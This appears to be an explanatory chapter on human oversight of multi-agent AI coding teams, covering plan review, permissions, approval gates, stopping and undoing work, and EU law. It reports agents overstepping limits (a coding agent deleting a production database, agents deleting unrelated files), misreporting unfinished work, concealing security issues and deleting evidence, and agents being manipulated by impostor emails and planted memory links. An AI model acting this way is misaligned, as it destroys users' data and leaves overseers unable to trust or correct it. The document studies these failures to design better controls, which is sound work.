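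Careful oversight also takes time. If it raises the engineer's interaction time from 4 minutes to 8, the fan-out from the original formula drops from 7 to 4. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, reports that new aids to oversight involve trade-offs between understanding the system, workload and the limits of human thinking.

### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

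One way to use limited attention is to let people shape the plan and leave most individual actions to the agents. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a prototype for this called AMBIPOM. A language model drafts a plan as a task graph, and agents for coding, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning carry it out. The user can inspect and change the graph before and during the run. He and colleagues classify these changes along three dimensions:

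| Dimension | Choices | Example from the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Give written feedback, or edit the graph directly | Write "test the date fields separately", or add that task by hand |
| Scope | Change the whole plan, or only a selected part | Redraft everything, or only the writer's tasks |
| Level | Make a single edit, or a compound one | Delete one arrow, or split the writer's task in two |

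Thirteen volunteers from one industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily, tested the prototype. Each person corrected eight plans, many of them faulty, using the full system for four and a simpler version for the rest. The simpler version offered only written feedback on the whole plan and single edits. The full system added feedback on selected parts and compound edits, such as merging or splitting tasks, which the model could help with.

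The additional tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. Average mental effort for direct editing fell from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while tasks took about eight minutes with either version. Participants answered 33 of 52 tasks correctly (63.5%) with the full system and 37 of 52 (71.2%) with the simpler one, a difference too small to show that the additional tools reduced accuracy.

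Ten of the thirteen participants inspected and corrected a plan before running it, and the other three ran it early to see what failed. As the sessions went on, participants trusted the model's help with editing more, and they went from examining intermediate results carefully to accepting answers that looked plausible. Reviewing plans therefore didn't prevent fatigue in these sessions, which lasted between 70 and 171 minutes.

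He and colleagues also tested how well a language model could repair 1,150 deliberately damaged plans when given instructions for the correction. On the mathematics problems, redrafting the whole plan led to a correct answer 84.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the model saw and revised only the selected part and 65.7% when it could also see the rest of the plan. The gap between redrafting everything and revising only the selected part was widest when the model had to merge parallel tasks (76.0% versus 2.0%), and almost as wide when it had to add a missing task (86.0% versus 12.8%). A local revision left the rest of the plan unchanged, but the new part often didn't fit it properly.

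He and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is checking changes and fitting them together rather than making them. They suggest that software should preview the effects of each change and warn about missing inputs, so that the engineer doesn't have to trace every arrow herself. The prototype used GPT-4o for planning, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

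## Permissions, approval gates and stopping a team

Even with a good plan, an agent may do something nobody planned. Developers therefore put fixed limits around adaptive control. The agents decide how to do the work, but rules written before the run restrict what they can do. The coding team might have four kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which actions an agent can take, and on what | The writer agent can change its own files but has no password for the public registry |
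| Budget | How much the agents can use | The team has 100,000 tokens |
| Approval gate | What can happen before a person agrees | Nothing goes to the registry until the engineer accepts it |
| Stop condition | How long the run can continue | The run ends after four hours |

Budgets need extra care when agents can start other agents, because each new agent could otherwise bring a new allowance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the shares that an agent hands out to add up to no more than its own budget:

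b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

If the orchestrator gives the reader and writer agents 40,000 tokens each, it has 20,000 left for everything else. Any helper that the reader agent starts must use part of the reader's 40,000. In 50 trials with a team of three agents, the shares never exceeded the total. But one agent used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget before the software halted it, so it makes sense to leave a margin when setting such limits.

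### Limits in instructions and limits in software

An engineer could write "never publish without asking me" in the agents' instructions, but this works only if the model applies the sentence correctly every time. She could instead keep the registry password in a separate program that publishes only after she agrees. Then even an agent that misunderstood her wishes couldn't publish without her approval. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that these two approval gates are not equivalent, and that the model should not be part of the system that enforces limits on it.

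Written limits can make agents less likely to exceed their task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often coding agents given harmless tasks did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code did so in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. But an instruction covers only what its writer thought of, and the agent has to recognise when it applies.

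An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how these controls can fail. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. In Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, says a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its login details during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the database that customers were using and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

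The agent had used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. Crane said he hadn't known that the token could delete customer data. Railway's system didn't require anyone to confirm the deletion.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated its rules. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it isn't good evidence of what caused the action. But the explanation quotes one of the agent's instructions, which prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume at a cloud provider is not a Git command, but a careful person would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database. The agent did not act on that reason.

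Software that blocked only those Git commands wouldn't have prevented the deletion either. A token limited to web domains would have prevented it, and so would a delay like the one Railway's website already applied to deletions made there by hand. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company recovered the database and now also delays deletions requested by programs by 48 hours. The delay protects customers however an agent interprets its instructions.

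### Checking rules before each action

Permissions are often too coarse, because the same action can be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for rules that software checks while an agent runs. A rule for the coding team might look like this:

```
rule @inspect_release
trigger
  publish
check
  !is_test_registry
enforce
  user_inspection
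end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the software check the rule. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the agent is about to publish somewhere other than a test registry, the software pauses for the engineer's decision. It could instead stop the agent, take a different action, or have the model re-examine its plan. A developer has to write `is_test_registry` as a small function that returns true or false.

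Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent hadn't written the dangerous code (333 of 364). Human reviewers allowed 58 of the flagged programs because they were harmless.

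In a second test, a simulated household robot without the rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in some categories, such as breaking things. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules would prevent dangers that nobody has described.

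The checks take very little time. Reading in a rule took 1.42 milliseconds and evaluating its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose average run lasted 25.4 seconds. If a rule requires a person to respond, the delay depends on how quickly that person answers.

AgentSpec checks the actions an agent requests, but a single request can start a program that does many other things. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules in the operating system, which handles every file change and network connection, whichever program makes it. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since its last edit. A helper agent inherits all the rules of the agent that started it, and can add rules but not remove them.

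ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of 190 recorded tasks, meaning that the agent corrected a violation or permitted work went ahead. Pattern-matching rules applied to the agent's requests, a method like AgentSpec's, scored 45.3%. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because two-thirds of the violations in the test happened inside programs or files where such rules could not detect them. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted tasks, nearly always because a model had translated a written rule too broadly. It slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% and a much more demanding job by up to 8.4%.

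Translation is hard to avoid. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 74% of the rules about observable actions depended on knowledge of the project or task. For example, applying the rule "Run the full test suite" requires knowing which command runs the tests.

### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Suppose a bank has reported a bug in the engineer's library and privately attached a file of real customer records. The reader agent needs the file to reproduce the bug. The documentation agent has permission to publish pages on the library's public website.

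| Action | Judged alone | What the team has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| The reader agent opens the bank's file | Permitted, because it has to reproduce the bug | Read private data |
| It sends the documentation agent three rows that trigger the bug | Permitted, because teammates may exchange messages | Read private data and passed it on |
| The documentation agent publishes a page with those rows as an example | Permitted, because publishing pages is its task | Read private data and published |

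An engineer reviewing each action separately could approve all three, especially if she had approval fatigue. The last request would not need to mention the bank.

Muruaga's remedy is a list of prohibited combinations of actions, in this case reading private data and publishing. The software must check for the pair in the history of the whole team, because neither agent has done both. The reader agent has read private data but published nothing, and the documentation agent has published but never opened the file. Since their combined history contains both actions, the software would block the page.

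*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input but unsafe as a pair. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. *ToolGuardian* (2026) offers some experimental support. When its researchers removed the part of their software that connects where data comes from with where it goes, the software still judged single actions correctly but failed on harmful combinations.

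The software needs a shared and reliable history to evaluate combinations of actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) therefore checks all agents' actions at one point, just before they take effect, and builds its history from what the software observes instead of what the agents report.

Muruaga tested his system by inserting the attacker's action directly into an agent's run, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. In four simulated workplaces, the rules cut the success rate of attempts to send data to outsiders from 75–100% to zero. They also lowered the agents' success rate on their proper tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Muruaga is an independent researcher testing his own design, and others have yet to confirm these figures.

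The coding team would have a similar problem. Once the reader agent opened the bank's file, the rule would stop every agent from publishing anything for the rest of the session, even pages unrelated to the bank. ActPlane can be more precise because it labels data and passes the label to whatever the data reaches. But anything an agent writes after reading the file also gets the label, so the restriction still spreads.

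Muruaga's guarantee holds only if someone has listed every dangerous combination of actions. With 20 kinds of action there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few people would review them all. It seems more practical to start from a harm, such as private data becoming public, and ask which actions could contribute to it.

### Approval gates that pause only part of the work

An approval gate is supposed to hold an action back until someone approves or rejects it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular agent frameworks, five of which offer a gate before an action. In all five, if the agents requested another action in the same step as the gated one, the other action went ahead during the pause.

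Suppose the coding team's orchestrator asks to publish the release and, in the same step, sends an email announcing it. The engineer sees a request to publish, finds a fault and refuses, but the library's users have already received the email.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions that ran alongside the gate took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. How often this matters depends on the model. Across ten invented tasks, GPT-4o requested a gated action alongside another action in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, while one DeepSeek model never did. On more natural tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so many developers may never encounter the problem.

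Khan's solution is a separate program that every outside effect must pass through. It held back the unwanted actions in all the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it cannot control actions that take another route. Khan is also an independent researcher evaluating his own solution.

### Stopping one agent, and stopping a team

Even a single agent can be hard to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to completion. According to the paper, a proper stop means that nothing new starts, open requests for approval close, and the model later receives an accurate account of what did and did not happen.

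A team adds further difficulties. Suppose the engineer halts the orchestrator while the coding team is preparing the release:

- The orchestrator has already sent the writer agent a new task. *Airlock* (2026) notes that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, agents that have received messages carry on after someone cancels the team's work.
- The reader agent has started a helper to collect sample files, and the engineer doesn't know that it exists.
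- The release script has uploaded the library to the registry but not yet the documentation that belongs with it.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent can start new work. In the LATTE teams, for example, the lead could reassign an inactive worker's task. If the engineer stopped only the worker, this safeguard might restart the task she wanted to end, so she would have to switch off the safeguard first. She would also need a record of every agent and program the team had started, kept where the agents can't change it.

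### Recording the state of a running team

Before restarting or undoing anything, the engineer needs to know how far the work had got. If she asks each agent in turn, their answers may be inconsistent. Suppose the orchestrator answers before it hands the date repair to the writer agent, and the writer agent answers after receiving it. The repair then appears in both accounts. If the writer agent answers before the handover and the orchestrator answers after it, the repair may appear in neither.

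Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) shows how to record the state of a whole network of computers while it keeps running. The computer that starts the snapshot records its own state, then sends a special message called a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. Every other computer does the same when it receives its first marker. After recording its own state, each computer also records the messages that arrive on each incoming channel until a marker arrives on that channel.

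For the orchestrator, the reader agent and the writer agent, it could go like this:

1. The orchestrator sends the writer agent the date repair. It then records that it has handed the task over, and sends markers to both agents.
2. The reader agent receives its marker, records its state, and sends markers to the other two.
3. The reader agent's marker reaches the writer agent before the orchestrator's message does. The writer agent records that it has no repair to do, and sends its own markers.
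4. The date repair arrives at the writer agent, followed by the orchestrator's marker. Because the task arrived after the writer agent recorded its state but before that marker, the snapshot lists it as in transit.

The repair appears exactly once in the snapshot. The team doesn't have to stop while the snapshot is taken, so the snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at one moment. It is still consistent, because the team could have passed through that combination between its state at the start of the snapshot and its state at the end.

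The method assumes that every channel delivers all its messages in order, and it requires the software to track every channel. But METR reported in August 2026, after the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, that agents had cooperated through a channel their designers had not provided for that purpose. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats such channels as another place where people may need to interrupt a system.

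Many teams don't need markers. If all messages pass through one program that works in rounds, as in LATTE, that program can save the whole team's state between rounds. Neither method captures what has happened outside the team, such as a half-finished upload to the registry.

### Undoing work that has left the team

Database engineers have long dealt with jobs that fail halfway. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed breaking a long job into steps and giving each one a compensating action, which counteracts it. If the job fails after step 2, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

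T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

The coding team's release could work this way:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: Label the code as version 2.4 | C₁: Remove the label | Nothing |
| T₂: Upload the library | C₂: Withdraw the version from the registry | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| T₃: Email the users | C₃: Send a correction | The original email |

Compensating for an action differs from reversing it, as the last column shows, so the steps that are hardest to undo are best put last, after every check that could still fail.

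This is harder in a team because other agents may already have used the result. If the documentation agent has linked to version 2.4, withdrawing that version breaks the link. *SagaLLM* (2025) records which steps depend on which, then compensates for them in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model for parts of this process, such as finding the information a compensating action needs, because the model can make mistakes. For a release with three known steps, the engineer can write the compensating actions herself.

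### Permissions that expire

A stop message may never reach an agent that has lost its connection. A lease avoids this problem because it is a permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. If the coding team's access to the registry depends on a five-minute lease, the engineer can stop renewing it, and within five minutes no agent can publish. The registry, or a program in front of it, has to check the lease, because an agent might not notice that its lease has expired.

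Stopping a team this way can take longer when agents start other agents. Suppose the orchestrator renews the reader agent's lease, and the reader agent renews its helper's. After the engineer stops renewing the orchestrator's lease, the orchestrator could still renew the reader agent's lease just before its own five minutes run out, and the reader agent could then do the same for its helper. The helper might keep its access for almost 15 minutes. If no lease can outlast the one above it, all three agents lose access within five minutes.

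Short leases stop a team sooner, but a brief fault in the program that renews them would halt all work. Cursor's agents sometimes failed to release their lock on the shared file. A lock with a lease would have expired and freed the file without anyone's help, although the software would still have to reject a late change from the previous holder.

### Actions that are safe to repeat

If the connection fails while the release script is uploading the library, the script can't determine whether the registry received the file. Not retrying could leave the release missing, but retrying could publish it twice.

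An operation is repeat-safe, or idempotent, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the version to 2.4" is repeat-safe, but "increase the version by 0.1" isn't. Developers can make an upload repeat-safe by giving each request a unique number. If a request with the same number arrives again, the registry returns its earlier response and changes nothing, so the script can safely resend it.

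Approval gates make it more important that steps are safe to repeat. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, restarts a step from the beginning when work resumes after an approval. If an agent sends an email and then asks for approval within the same step, it sends the email again after the approval. The other three frameworks with gates kept a record of finished work and didn't repeat it. Compensating actions, such as undoing a release, should also be safe to repeat, because a failure can interrupt them too.

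### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for certain purposes, such as hiring, and safety components in regulated products. A team of agents that ranked job applicants would qualify, but one that added a file format to a software library probably would not.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

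- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state"

The article does not require a person to approve every action. For most high-risk systems, an organisation could combine automatic limits with a person who monitors the work and can step in. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

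The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

A safe halt may be the hardest requirement to apply to a team of agents. *The Law of Stop* argues that whether a system has reached a safe state depends on which part of it someone stopped and what was preserved at each step. If the engineer's stop button halts every model but leaves the library in the registry without its documentation, someone still has to finish or withdraw the release.

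## Where AI agents differ from human team members

Some of the designs described so far treat agents as colleagues. MetaGPT gives them job titles, for example, and STEAM's rules rely on each member to tell the others if it can't continue. Other designs treat agents as computers on a network. Agents differ from both people and computers, and each difference undermines some designs and helps others.

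### What people expect of a colleague

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, drew on studies of human teams to describe what joint work requires:

- The members agree, often without saying so, to work together and to warn the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact.
- They can predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own.
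- They can direct one another, and they respond when conditions change.
- They maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

A shared record alone does not create common ground. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. Similarly, when a new task appears in a shared task graph, the agents it affects may not have taken it into account.

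Klein and colleagues also describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the problem only when the automation nears its limit, and have to take over late and unprepared. A coding agent that spends an hour working around a faulty data structure could leave the engineer in a similar position.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe coactive design, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. By 2014, its developers had three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Christoffersen and Woods had already argued for observability and directability in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002).

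Adjustable autonomy is about who should make a decision, while coactive design is about what the other team members need, regardless of who makes it. For example, if the writer agent decides how to read an ambiguous date field, the engineer still needs to see which reading it chose, know how it will treat similar fields, and be able to change its choice.

### Mistakes that look like finished work

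A computer that crashes stops answering, and methods such as heartbeats rely on this to detect failures. An agent that fails is more likely to produce something wrong that looks right. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their comparison with distributed systems, because the theory of those systems often assumes well-defined failures.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, give an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. A coding agent added one line to make searches return an extra identifier, but the change failed. One reviewing agent had found the change plausible and given it an 85% chance of being correct. Another, told to look for bugs, noticed that a later step would leave the identifier out of the result and gave the change a 25% chance.

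Engineers often protect against faults by having several machines do the same work and taking a majority vote. This works best when the machines fail independently. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and on a share c of questions all the agents give the same answer. The majority is then wrong with probability

E = c · 0.2 + (1 − c) · M

where M is the error rate of a majority of independent agents.

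| Agents voting | Errors if independent (c = 0) | Errors if alike on half the questions (c = 0.5) | Errors if always alike (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 20% |

Kaddour and colleagues offer some evidence of how often agents are wrong together. They asked three models from different companies to forecast whether agents would succeed at coding tasks. All three made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct. The models mostly seem to have been too optimistic in general, so this doesn't show that they misread the same code in the same way. When the models had to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were correct.

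Copies of a single model have even more in common. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Two of them, Doug and Mira, used the same Claude Opus model. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the chat account, where a real impostor could also have answered. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

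Copies don't always behave alike. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later discussed what had happened and agreed to be more cautious. These are individual cases, and Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often such failures occur.

A second agent is most useful when it has something the first lacked, such as a test result or an instruction to look for faults. Using a different model doesn't guarantee a stricter review. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code more favourably than other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code more favourably than its own.

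### Unfinished work reported as done

Another of Shapira and colleagues' agents, Ash, promised a researcher who wasn't its owner that it would keep a fictional password secret. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and after she pressed it, Ash reset its whole email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the reset had only cut off its own access, and the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

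Controlled tests suggest misleading reports are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents were more likely to miss planted defects in runs with false claims than in runs where they opened every file.

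Agents can be more likely to report unfinished work as complete after handing it over. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when an agent lost a tool it needed and another system became responsible for the unfinished step. The two changes happened together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In the coding team, the writer agent might report that it had published the release when it had only passed the job to the release script.

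Agents can also fail to report problems they have noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file could run in place of a trusted software module. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of them, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run.

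These results show that a team of agents cannot rely on its members' reports of what they have finished. LATTE lets a worker mark its own task as done, and the Basic Compact expects a member in trouble to warn the others. It is safer for software to check the result directly, for example by running the tests or recording which files an agent opened. Such a record can prove that an agent skipped a file, but not that it understood the files it opened.

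### Agreement without the best answer

Discussion among colleagues can bring out what the best-informed person knows. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with agents. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team took a majority vote.

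The AI teams' error was on average 78.7% greater than that of the expert agent working alone. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help, and their error was then 81.8% greater than the expert's. In earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The non-expert agents tended to compromise. In one discussion, the expert refused to rank a portable heater higher, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent then proposed moving it up anyway, as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors, and larger teams did worse relative to the expert. But compromise also limited the damage from an agent that tried to sabotage the ranking.

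That exercise used small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also gave mixed teams, which included stronger models, 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
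| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's main result is that teams lose up to 41.1% compared with their best member. The baseline for that figure is the last column, a score a team could reach only by always knowing which member was right. Teams scored within two points of the best single model on four tests and were clearly worse only in mathematics.

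Teams that knew the expert for each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The researchers could identify that expert because they knew which models did best on each question, but a working team wouldn't have this information. The evidence against teams is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests, but it gives little reason to hold a discussion among four agents when one is known to be best. If the reader agent knows the date formats best, the engineer can give it that decision.

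Agents sometimes fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent received a random starting number between 0 and 50, and the agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of these numbers. Each round, the agents proposed numbers with reasons, read one another's proposals, and voted on whether to stop.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number. A warning about possible saboteurs reduced one model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

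Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger one succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, so current frontier models might do much better. Still, when there are no saboteurs, an ordinary program could solve the problem in one round by collecting the starting numbers and choosing the lowest.

Computer scientists also know when agreement is possible despite faulty members. If every member can message every other, a method exists that guarantees agreement among N members, B of them faulty, if and only if

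N ≥ 3B + 1

A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty member. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when a group easily meets this condition. The theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents discussing a question in their own words aren't following that algorithm.

### How well agents predict their own success

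A rule for asking a person usually depends on how likely the agent is to be right without help. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can judge this. In one experiment, they offered models a series of nine coding jobs, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit is

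p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a model should accept a job if p is above 0.5. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could complete about half of them.

The models' decisions to accept or decline jobs were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Every model still overestimated its chances after seeing how earlier jobs turned out. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn more, mainly by declining more jobs, but became only slightly better at recognising which jobs they could do.

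Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one agent wrote the code and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the code was correct. The last two columns show how well these estimates separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the code | Separation before work began | Separation after seeing the code |
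|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they give no sign that seeing the finished code helped.

More recent results are similar. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), every model predicted, before starting, a higher success rate than it achieved on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

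Suppose the coding team has a rule that an agent must ask the engineer whenever it estimates its chance of success at below 60%. An agent that estimates 73% for every task but succeeds at only 35% of them never asks. The engineer could use past results to correct for this optimism, and Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction almost eliminated GPT's average error. But if the agent can't tell its good work from its bad work, the corrected estimate is close to 35% for every task, so the agent asks about all of them.

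Estimates made during the work have the same weakness. When agents judged partly finished attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell by 46 points for attempts that succeeded and by 38 for those that failed, so a falling estimate did not signal failure. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself. An engineer can't assume either trend will hold for her own team.

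Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence but roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered them more for bad code, although the difference could be due to chance. It seems safer for the team to decide when to ask based on facts that software can check, such as whether the tests failed or whether anyone could undo the action.

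### Instructions, memory and responsibility

Agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, whereas computers on a network exchange messages in a fixed format. A model also receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that agents therefore can't reliably authenticate instructions, even if their system prompt names their owner.

Before resetting its email, the agent Ash asked for confirmation from the researcher who wanted the email deleted, rather than from its owner. The owner then had to reinstall the email software. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when someone asked for the full email containing it. An approval gate should therefore use verified accounts to determine who can approve an action, rather than let the agent infer this from the conversation.

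Common ground is also harder to maintain because an agent can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. Shapira and colleagues' agents kept notes in files they could rewrite. After a researcher planted a link to an editable "constitution" in an agent's memory, the agent shared the link with another agent without being asked. In a different test, an agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself.

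Klein and colleagues observe that organisations with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. Agents that start each session with only their notes are an extreme case of the same problem, which is a good reason to keep tasks and decisions in a shared record outside any agent's memory. Fixed procedures may also make agents more predictable, since Klein and colleagues warn that a more adaptable agent can be harder to predict.

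An agent's promise also means less than a colleague's. The agent Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied whenever someone new addressed it. In the Coordinator, a promise committed a person, who would have to answer for breaking it, whereas an agent has no job or reputation to lose in the same way.

Responsibility therefore remains with people and organisations, but it can be hard to say which ones. Shapira and colleagues consider who might be responsible for Ash's email reset: the person who asked for it, the owner who set no access limits, the developers of the agent software, or the company that trained the model. They don't settle the question, but argue that those who build and deploy agents should state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve. For the coding team, a named person should therefore be responsible for every decision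 the agents can make, including those nobody reviews.

### What is easier with agents

A team of agents is in some ways easier to control than a team of people. Developers can copy an agent and run the same task many times. Berdoz and colleagues repeated each arrangement 25 times, but nobody could rerun the print shop's first months without PF2. The engineer could use copies to compare two ways of dividing the work before relying on either.

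Software can also pause an agent and restart it later from a saved state. Unlike a person, the agent won't get bored or take another job while it waits for the engineer, although its teammates may still need its work. If the saved state contains a mistake, the restarted agent will probably build on it.

An agent's work is also easier to log than a person's. The printers had to record their own work, which took time and left gaps. Software can record an agent's commands and file changes as they happen. In the tests with planted modules, some agents deleted or overwrote the evidence that the code had run, but independent file-system logs preserved it. Logs can't show everything that influenced a model's choice, and someone still has to examine them.

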